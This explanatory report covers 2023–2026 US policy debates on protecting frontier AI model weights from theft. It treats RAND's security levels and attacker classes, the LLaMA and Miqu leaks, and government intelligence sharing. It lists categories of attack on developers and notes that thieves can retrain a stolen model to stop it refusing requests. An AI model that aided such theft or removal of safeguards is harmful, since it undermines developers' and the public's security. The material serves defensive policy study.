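# What policy researchers asked government to do to secure frontier AI model weights, 2023–2024

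## What are model weights, and why did protecting them become a question for government?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns during training. They determine most of what the system can do, and they are stored in files that a person can copy. In 2023 and 2024, some American policy researchers warned that foreign governments or criminals might steal the weights of frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The researchers wanted the US government to help prevent this, but their proposals differed on how to divide the work between government and developers, the companies that train such models.

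Four organisations recur in this debate. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation with long ties to the US defence establishment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research centre at Georgetown University. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy.

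Much of the discussion draws on a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, which introduced a scale of five security levels. They interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior people at frontier developers. RAND funded the work with gifts from its supporters. The study addressed only what developers should do, explicitly leaving out what governments could add.

### What a copy of the weights is worth

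A developer first chooses a model's architecture, the pattern of calculations that turns an input into an output. The numbers in those calculations start out roughly random. In training, computers run huge amounts of text through the model, compare its guess at each next word with the actual word, and shift every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The final numbers are the weights. Using the finished model to answer a question, which is called inference, uses the weights without changing them.

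Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the very high cost of training it and pays only for running it (inference), which is far cheaper. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of inference below half a cent per thousand tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and three words make about four tokens. RAND also gives the price as $0.0065 per word, but by its own figures that is the price of a thousand words. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

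These sums are now out of date. Developers invest billions of dollars in their models, according to an Israeli news report, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). The argument depends on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. The more a model costs to train, the more a thief saves by stealing a copy.

A rival that wanted to rebuild the weights without stealing them would need the computing power, the training data and the developer's improvements to the training method. A thief needs only knowledge of the architecture and enough hardware to run the model, and RAND researchers thought that a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this with a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. The thief can also retrain that copy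 to stop it refusing requests.

The size of model weights makes them somewhat easier to protect. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the range of terabytes, which fits on a few portable drives but is large enough to make an unauthorised transfer easier to notice or block. The architecture contains far less information, so an engineer can memorise it. Many staff also need to know the architecture, whereas few need to read the full weights. RAND focused on protecting the weights because they are the most valuable part of the system and one of the more practical parts to defend.

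### Theft, open release and distillation

Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download, study and alter the model. RAND noted that there is then no reason to guard individual copies. Proposals to prevent theft therefore concern only the weights that developers keep private, and a person can favour open release of many models while wanting strong security for the rest.

Whether government should restrict open release was a separate dispute. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to track how long open models take to match the leading closed ones. That interval also matters for theft, because a thief gains little if an equally capable model is already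 free, and the case for costly protection weakens. Chinese developers have since embraced open release, and researchers who spoke to CBS News for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) believe that this is narrowing the capability gap between China and the United States.

In distillation, a rival puts many questions to a model, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. This doesn't require access to the weights, so securing them does not prevent it. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

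### Two leaks

RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The first was LLaMA, a set of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. They then spread by torrent, which lets users share files directly with each other, so there was no central copy to take down. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

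LLaMA became the most powerful language model that the public could download. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that Meta was in the worst possible position, because its model was still relatively closed to ordinary people but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, wrote that same week that each additional model in circulation was another chance for somebody to find a dangerous ability in it, and that policy discussions were therefore moving towards controlling models and the computers that train them. Meta defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) noted that the company kept its policy of open research.

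The second case involved the French developer Mistral. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and testers found that it came close to GPT-4 on at least one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The files held a compressed version of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and had, in Mensch's words, distributed "quite openly". He does not seem to have asked for its removal, but he commented under the post that the uploader might consider giving credit.

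The Mistral leak is the weaker example, given how relaxed the company was about the model. In both cases, the weights leaked after the company itself had given them to outsiders. The leaks are good evidence that nobody can recall a copy once it has leaked, but neither account describes a break-in or a foreign intelligence service, so the researchers' fear of state theft had to rest on other grounds.

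### Why a developer might protect its weights too little

Any developer has a commercial reason to protect weights that were expensive to develop. RAND added a second reason, public security, because a stolen model might one day help someone mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The case for government involvement starts from the difference between the developer's commercial interest and the public's interest in security.

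Suppose a developer spends *s* dollars on security, and each additional dollar reduces the probability of theft, *p(s)*, by less than the one before. A theft would cost the developer *L* and everyone else *H*. A developer that considers only its own losses will stop spending when another dollar reduces its expected loss, *p(s) × L*, by only a dollar. If *H* is greater than zero, this is too soon from the public's point of view, because another dollar would still reduce the total expected loss, *p(s) × (L + H)*, by more than a dollar.

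Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new isolated network costs $20 million and lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points. If theft would cost the developer $200 million, the network saves the developer $10 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer has good reason not to build it. If theft would also do $1 billion of harm to other people, the network is worth $60 million to society as a whole, or three times what it costs.

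Competition probably makes this worse, because security takes time as well as money. Brianna Rosen, a former official of the White House National Security Council, told the Financial Times in December 2026 that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening supply chains and letting fewer employees near sensitive material. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), which summarised that report, added that such steps could slow model development. A developer that took them when its rivals did not would risk falling behind. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, concluded that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

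The same report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But the company had conceded in August that its safeguards did not cover state attackers using previously unknown software flaws. This fits the theory that developers underspend, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the strongest states are extremely hard to keep out however much a company spends. Requiring companies to do more would address underspending, but if the attackers are simply too strong, companies need help that they cannot buy.

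The size of *H* is also uncertain. It depends on how dangerous the stolen model is and on whether the thief could have got something similar elsewhere, and RAND's report acknowledged a lively debate over whether some models need securing at all. But it argued that developers alone should not make that decision, because one security team's idiosyncratic view of the risks could have consequences far beyond its company. It said policymakers therefore need to be able to discuss a developer's security with the developer in terms both understand.

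### Matheny's testimony, March and April 2023

Jason Matheny, RAND's president and a former White House official, made an early version of this argument in testimony to Congress. RAND then managed four research centres for the federal government, three of them for the Department of Defense, though Matheny said the opinions he gave there were his own.

Matheny first appeared before the Senate's homeland security committee on 8 March 2023, five days after LLaMA leaked on 4chan. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) pointed out that commercial companies drive AI development and often stand outside the country's national security frameworks. He was concerned about the theft of hardware, and proposed that government treat the high-performance computers used for AI as critical infrastructure and consider tracking where they go. His written statement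 did not mention the theft of models.

On 19 April 2023, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) advised a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Department of Defense should write strong cybersecurity requirements into its contracts with AI developers to prevent the theft of large models. He also suggested using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He gave a training run of more than 10²⁷ bit operations as an example of a large one.

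Matheny was blunter in his spoken remarks. He told the senators that he lay awake worrying about the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons against which no reliable defence exists. He thought the most likely source of such AI was a model "stolen from the United States" or one that others had built with American technology, chips or chipmaking equipment. He called the developers' weak cybersecurity the strongest argument for a pause in AI development. He said government should concentrate on areas where the market fails or where only government has the authority to act, and he included security requirements for the leading developers among them. His warning was a forecast based on long experience of intelligence work, and he cited no actual theft of a frontier model by a foreign state.

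### The 2023 commitments and the executive order

The Biden administration acted twice in 2023, first by agreement with companies and then by order. In July, seven companies accepted the eight voluntary commitments set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the third commitment, they promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". They agreed to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak the weights, and store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment.

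Two features of the wording limited this promise. It applied only to models more powerful overall than the frontier of the day, and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that a new one would have to surpass. The promise therefore did not cover GPT-4's own weights. The companies also agreed to protect weights as well as they protected their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets, a commercial standard that is too low if the public-harm argument is right. The White House, however, described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. Eight more companies joined in September, when officials called weights "the most essential part of an AI system" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

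On 30 October 2023, the White House imposed binding requirements through Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, the law Matheny had named in April. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report regularly on any "dual-use foundation models" (roughly, large general-purpose models that could threaten national security) that they were developing or intended to develop. Companies had to disclose who owned and possessed the weights, and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". They also had to report how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats. Until the Secretary defined which models were covered, the requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

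The clause required developers to describe their security but set no minimum standard for it. A company with poor defences could comply by reporting them accurately. But the clause gave officials a legal way to obtain information that developers had previously shared only voluntarily.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). His own order on the subject, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, invites developers to submit new models for government review before wider release but does not compel them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His memorandum three days later directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the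 security of data centres and advanced AI, which may include information sharing, joint testing and technical support.

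## How far can a developer get without government help?

RAND's 2024 study is the fullest account of what a developer can do alone, because it covers only measures a company could take itself. Its benchmarks imply that a well-run company could reach the third of the five security levels with its own staff and money. Reaching the fourth would disrupt the company's ordinary work, and nobody could reach the fifth in mid-2024.

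RAND had published an interim version in 2023. Its five authors included Jason Matheny, who had warned the Senate about stolen models that spring. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, the team had by then counted 40 ways to steal weights. The article mentions no proposals for government in the interim report. But Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, told VentureBeat that models could plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years, and that the industry was not on track to protect them from the attackers who would then want them. RAND announced the final version on 30 May 2024 in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*.

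### How RAND built its scale

The researchers interviewed 32 people, 18 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies: eight senior security staff, six other senior staff and four independent AI experts who used to work there. The others were six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The 18 know the companies' systems best, but their present or former employers would bear the cost of meeting a demanding benchmark. The experts RAND thanked by name include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and Anne Neuberger, who said in 2026 that developers should have to do more.

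The final study lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing staff credentials, defeating the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks on AI software itself, interception of data or entry to isolated networks, physical intrusion, compromise of suppliers, and human intelligence (recruiting, deceiving or coercing people). The researchers included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully. They also included methods that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

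Experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score represents the chance that a single operation using that method would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. An operation counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it didn't obtain them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND used a rough "center of mass" of their opinions. It overruled the experts where known cases contradicted them.

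Eight of the 38 attack methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker but higher for one or both of the two state classes. A company could defend itself well against criminals for years without having to think about those eight.

The scores also understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a hypothetical 5 per cent chance per attempt, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

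### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines them by the size of the operation. A sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), kept the same definitions.

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
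| OC2 | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year, with the resources of a state | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
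| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few top priorities |

The top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The budgets probably understate what states can do. A state that has already paid to find a flaw in common software can use it against many targets, so another operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND therefore warned against judging a system's security by the cost of breaking into it.

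Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection that a developer needs against the attacker class with the same number. The researchers assigned each defensive measure to the level of the weakest attacker class that could use the method it blocks, then adjusted the lists in rounds of consultation with the experts. The resulting levels are informed judgements, which the team did not test by, for example, building an SL3 system and paying professionals to attack it. RAND said the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, though others have since considered basing federal rules on them.

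### What each level costs

SL1 should stop amateurs. A developer can meet much of that standard by renting computers from a large cloud provider, turning on standard protections and installing updates within a few weeks.

SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. It consists mainly of good ordinary practice, applied everywhere. The developer keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, hires outsiders to test its defences, and has a qualified team on call at all hours. None of this interferes much with research. But SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

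At SL3 the developer has to treat its own staff as a possible threat. It runs background checks on every employee and screens those with access to sensitive systems every six months. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and sensitive actions require a security review first. The security team has at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of the workforce if that is larger. Researchers would notice the difference, because much popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives the user full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. A developer at SL3 would still be recognisable as a technology company. The disputed reviews of December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below this level.

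SL4 is much more disruptive. Changes to the software that guards the weights wait at least 24 hours so that several people can review them. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they depend on so much outside code. The developer would have to put great effort into securing them or build its own. Staff leave their phones outside sensitive areas, and the company vets its investors. The security team can veto even commercially important product decisions.

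SL4 also needs a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level hacking, in both attack and defence. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees when VentureBeat interviewed Clinton, so such a team would have been a third of the company. Clinton said he already spent almost half his time protecting the file that held Anthropic's model weights. He also said that qualified security engineers were in short supply and that specialists in AI security did not exist. A developer can outbid other companies for security staff, but many people who have carried out attacks for a state presumably learned the work in government.

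RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. An SL1 to SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. For example, engineers are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to diagnose an urgent fault. RAND did not believe that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with products then on the market. It tried to include only measures that required development work rather than new science, but some of the equipment did not yet exist.

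The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if it should hold even when an attacker has defeated all the others. If an attacker has a one-in-five chance of defeating any given layer, and the layers really are independent, the chance of defeating two is 4 per cent and of defeating four is 0.16 per cent. Real layers tend to share administrators and suppliers, so the true gain is smaller. Extra layers also don't protect a copy of the weights left outside them. RAND stressed that heavy spending against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

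### Access to stored weights, from SL3 to SL5

The change from one level to the next is clearest in the rules on who can access the stored weights and how. At SL2, all the relevant developers may have access. At SL3, even authorised researchers can no longer read the file directly, and RAND proposed several ways for them to keep working. They might use the model only through narrow software reviewed by the security team, such as a program that takes in text and returns text. They might run any code they like on a server that sends back very little data. Or they might work freely in a guarded room, on a computer not connected to any outside network. RAND would allow up to 100 people to use the server, 50 to use the room and 20 to make copies of the weights.

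The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are large. RAND suggested capping output at less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a model of one terabyte, that is 10 gigabytes a year, so copying the whole file would take a century. But a compressed copy might be nearly as useful to a thief, and RAND advised developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. Stealing that part would take ten years, which is probably still long enough to make the theft pointless.

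RAND's other example is much looser. It would allow each researcher a gigabyte of output a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, more than half of the same file. The figures were only illustrations, but they differ by a factor of 60, and anyone writing a rule from them would have to choose between them.

At SL4 the developer keeps weights only in protected setups that are physically separate from everything else, and enforces the data-rate limit in hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry much data. The limit applies to every connection, including the one that serves customers, whereas at SL3 it applied to some kinds of internal access. RAND's example limit is 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, which for the one-terabyte model is about 1.6 kilobytes per second, or a few hundred tokens of text. A service with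 thousands of simultaneous users would therefore need many protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights to guard.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and shielded even while processing it. The key to the weights never leaves the protected hardware, which runs only code that auditors have approved. In mid-2024 this technology was not ready for routine use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against physical tampering with the chip. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4's storage rules, though a more specialised service might. Many developers rent their computers, so whether they can reach SL4 depends on what their suppliers are willing to build.

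At SL5, training and most or all of the research that needs direct access move to a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave it by any route, and several people must review whatever does. That arrangement can't serve customers, so for them RAND proposed a sealed device modelled on the hardware that guards the most sensitive encryption keys. The device would run the model and allow limited retraining but could not give out the weights, and these limits would be built into the hardware. It still had to be developed, and RAND recommended specialised guidance from national security agencies on making its casing tamperproof.

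### What the study leaves to government

RAND declined to say which models need which level. A developer or an official can use the scale to see roughly what it takes to resist a given attacker, but they have to decide whether a model is dangerous or valuable enough to justify the cost. RAND's most direct statement about government is that carrying out all of the SL5 measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". It did not say which agency should help, on what terms or at whose expense.

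The detailed benchmarks suggest that the need for help starts earlier. At SL4, RAND wanted the developer to monitor people with direct access to the weights under a programme comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons, with support from counterintelligence agencies "if possible". It also wanted outside testers with a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. A company can hire former officials to test its defences, but it can't hire a counterintelligence service or search government records to find out whether a job applicant is known to such a service.

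Some of the study's evidence complicates the case for government doing more. RAND cited the US intelligence community's judgment, in its 2023 threat assessment, that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. RAND concluded that the requirements and resources those sectors receive are not enough to keep foreign states out consistently. This suggests that treating AI computers as critical infrastructure, as Matheny had proposed, would not by itself protect them. The analysis also assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. RAND thought developers would find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose own intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

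The study ends with a call for others to define each actor's role more clearly. RAND returned to that question in 2025 in a separate report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 to be a little stricter and others a little looser. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, including the most capable states. Others thought no system could ever do much to hinder an OC5 operation.

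Government's role depends on who is right. If SL3 is enough, a developer can protect its weights with its own money, and government's main task is to make sure that it does. If RAND's benchmarks are about right, government has to supply things that a company can't buy, certainly for SL5 and probably for parts of SL4. If nothing stops the most capable states, even generous help would at best delay them, and officials would need to plan for what happens after a theft. RAND considered that subject important but did not cover it.

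Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a study of public cases would underestimate what states can do. The experts disagreed most about physical intrusion, suppliers, interception and human intelligence, and least about ordinary hacking. Academics seldom study the first four, and fewer attackers use them, so a company can learn little about them from its own experience. Agencies with classified records are better placed to judge. Those records may not support the pessimists' views, since people who investigate successful espionage see mostly the successes. Still, a developer aiming above SL3 seems to lack information as well as money and equipment.

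Experts also disagreed about whether some security measures were worth the disruption. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND thought that narrower ways of using the weights would ease this conflict considerably. Experts also argued heatedly about limiting output. Supporters thought it an extremely useful safeguard that would barely affect legitimate use, while critics thought it ineffective and very harmful to that use. They disagreed partly because, as the arithmetic for SL4 shows, a limit that hardly affects one researcher can severely restrict a public service.

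Experts overwhelmingly agreed on two recommendations, sound basic infrastructure and, as the next big step, confidential computing. They also broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. But they agreed more about which measures belonged at each security level than about which mattered most, so a developer that can't afford every measure gets little help in choosing. RAND's general advice was to finish one level before spending heavily on the next. A developer that needs to move up several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures early, since some could take years.

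### The knowledge that weight security leaves exposed

Even if a developer protected its weights perfectly, others could still obtain its knowledge of how to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address this problem in the sequel, which RAND published on 20 July 2026. They call such knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

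Algorithmic insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. For language models, that amount halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a factor of about 2.8 a year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to three. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works at once, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it.

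The defences that suit weights work badly for insights. Weights are a huge file that a developer can confine to a few servers. An insight may exist in code, documents, messages and the memories of dozens of people, and limiting outgoing data is useless when the secret fits into a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that an idea as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND's study drew on 20 experts in all, who consistently ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the top threat. The study lists 44 methods of attack, 38 from the earlier work on weights and six new.

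Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels to supplement the protection of the weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that each person learns only what their job requires. At the second level, this is an informal habit. At the third, the developer defines its compartments, lists who may enter each one and has them sign separate confidentiality agreements. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so that a spy who got a job in one would not gain access to the rest. At the fifth, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, and staff accept travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and possibly living on site.

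Restrictions like these would hurt research more than a locked server does, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The study takes no position on which insights should be restricted. A company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second.

In 2024 RAND expected developers to need government help for SL5, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that some measures at the fourth insight level, as well as the fifth, might be impossible without it. Their examples include vetting staff to government standards and isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping. They advise companies that may need the fifth level to approach the national security community as early as possible, because the preparations can take years. The experts they consulted disagreed about the physical measures, largely according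 to background. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

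## What intelligence should government share with developers, and through which body?

A developer can record every login to its servers and still not know who is behind a suspicious one. Intelligence agencies intercept communications and recruit informants abroad, so they may learn that a foreign service is targeting a company, which supplier it plans to go through, or which employee it hopes to recruit. A company can't lawfully collect most of this information itself.

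CNAS, a think tank, was more specific in *Adversarial Distillation*, published on 2 June 2026. It wanted the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend American networks, to tell developers who is behind anonymous accounts, what links those people have to a state, and whether attacks on several companies form one campaign. The paper is about distillation, but a company guarding its weights would want the same information.

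CNAS pointed out that government, for its part, lacks the detailed view that companies have of their own systems. An agency might know that a hacking group has a new tool, but not that the tool is already running inside a developer's network. Most proposals would therefore have government and developers share threat intelligence with each other.

### How a warning travels

Intelligence agencies collect information according to a list of priorities, so if threats to AI developers rank low, few people will be looking for them. Someone then has to declassify the findings or rewrite them to conceal how the agency obtained them. Information that is still too sensitive can go only to people with security clearances, in rooms built for classified material, and CNAS noted that few AI companies have such staff or such rooms. The cleared employee must then get the company's defences changed, often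 by engineers who have no clearance and can't be told why. Finally, the company reports back to the agency. If it found the described activity in its logs, the agency learns more about the attacker and can warn the next target.

A warning is most likely to lose its value when the agency rewrites it for developers. Suppose an agency learns that a foreign service has recruited someone at a developer with 2,000 staff. If the warning says only that, and checking one person properly takes a day, checking everyone would take one investigator about eight years. If the warning also names the team of 20 who maintain the servers that hold the weights, the checks would take 20 days. But if only three foreign officials knew which team the recruit worked in, and one of them is the agency's informant, naming the team could get the informant caught.

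### Who asked for sharing, and when

On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and former White House official, proposed six actions to a Senate subcommittee. One was a "safe harbor" in which companies and government could share safety and security problems in AI systems and work out solutions together (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). That December, Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne told a House hearing that defenders talk to each other too little, while attackers trade code on forums. He wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defence, to focus on setting up a reporting system, according to Tech Policy Press.

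CSET came to the subject later. Its executive director, Dewey Murdick, testified twice in 2023, beside Matheny in June and beside Alstott in September. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), he advised the House science committee on 22 June to track the harms that AI systems cause, encourage outside auditing and consider a new oversight body. He called policies that hold back adversaries "tech protect", but his example was export controls on chips.

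Murdick came closest to addressing model theft in September, when he asked for better "quality and security" in the training resources and pre-trained models on which many AI systems depend (Murdick, 2023, a second *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*). In June he had asked only for better quality. He seems to have meant that people should be able to rely on these shared components. Neither statement mentions stolen weights or suggests that agencies brief developers about attackers, and the information sharing he recommended was between federal agencies. CSET's written follow-up to a Senate hearing also concentrated on reports of harm. On this evidence, CSET was not an early advocate of securing model weights.

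CSET gave a fuller account in a 2025 article, *Beyond Corporate Promises*. It warned that the most advanced American models were vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could quickly adapt stolen weights to its own ends. CSET mainly proposed cheap steps that agencies could often take under existing powers, such as exchanging threat intelligence with developers and teaching them good security practice, but it did not think these would be enough against a state. It argued that protecting a model used by many untrusted people is so difficult that even developing the option could take years. It suggested that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that works with AI companies, explore a joint effort by several agencies.

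### What the October 2024 memorandum ordered

President Joe Biden gave agencies instructions in the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, issued on 24 October 2024, between Murdick's testimony and CSET's article. The memorandum warned that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American advances in AI. It listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage among the methods competitors had used before.

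The firmest orders were about collecting intelligence. Officials had 90 days to recommend changes to the country's intelligence priorities that would help agencies better identify threats to the AI industry. They had 180 days to find the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The first deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office, which left much of the work to his successor's officials.

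The memorandum's orders on passing information to companies were looser. Its section on foreign intelligence threats promised "appropriate Government assistance" to outside organisations "as necessary". A later clause told the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA's AI Security Center to publish unclassified guidance on known threats and good practice "where appropriate". The White House fact sheet, archived by the American Presidency Project, was more emphatic. It called rivals' operations against the AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority" and said agencies had to give developers the timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information they needed. The memorandum's classified annex may be more specific, but a developer could not have relied on the promise of "appropriate" assistance to get a briefing.

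### Why companies want legal protection first

A company that reports an attack takes several risks. Customers or shareholders may sue and use the report as evidence. Competitors that exchange information can appear to be colluding. Once the federal government has a document, a journalist, a rival or a regulator may obtain it.

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tried to remove the second worry. CNAS quotes their statement that "properly designed" sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and limited and doesn't concern matters such as prices. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical signs of an attack such as a malicious internet address. A company that follows the law's rules,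 which include removing irrelevant personal information, is protected from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over the sharing itself. It can still be held liable for weak security that let the attacker in. The government must also keep the information it receives out of freedom-of-information releases.

Alstott's safe harbour would be broader, because it would cover problems in the AI systems themselves. A developer might find, for example, that its model gives dangerous help with biology, even though no attacker is involved. Alstott's spoken outline left open whether a regulator could act on such a report, and whether a company that had ignored the problem for months would still qualify. Whoever drafted the rules would also have to decide what the protection covered. If it covered the underlying fault, a company could escape blame for its failings by reporting them, but if it covered only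 the act of reporting, cautious lawyers might still advise silence.

The 2015 law applies fairly well to weight theft through a hacked network, but probably not to suspicion of a named employee, which concerns a person rather than a technical sign. CNAS thinks the law also applies poorly to distillation, because the culprits misuse a commercial service instead of breaking into a network. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but nobody has settled whether that allows sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the two agencies to issue new guidance allowing companies to exchange account details, network origins and patterns of use, but not the content of conversations.

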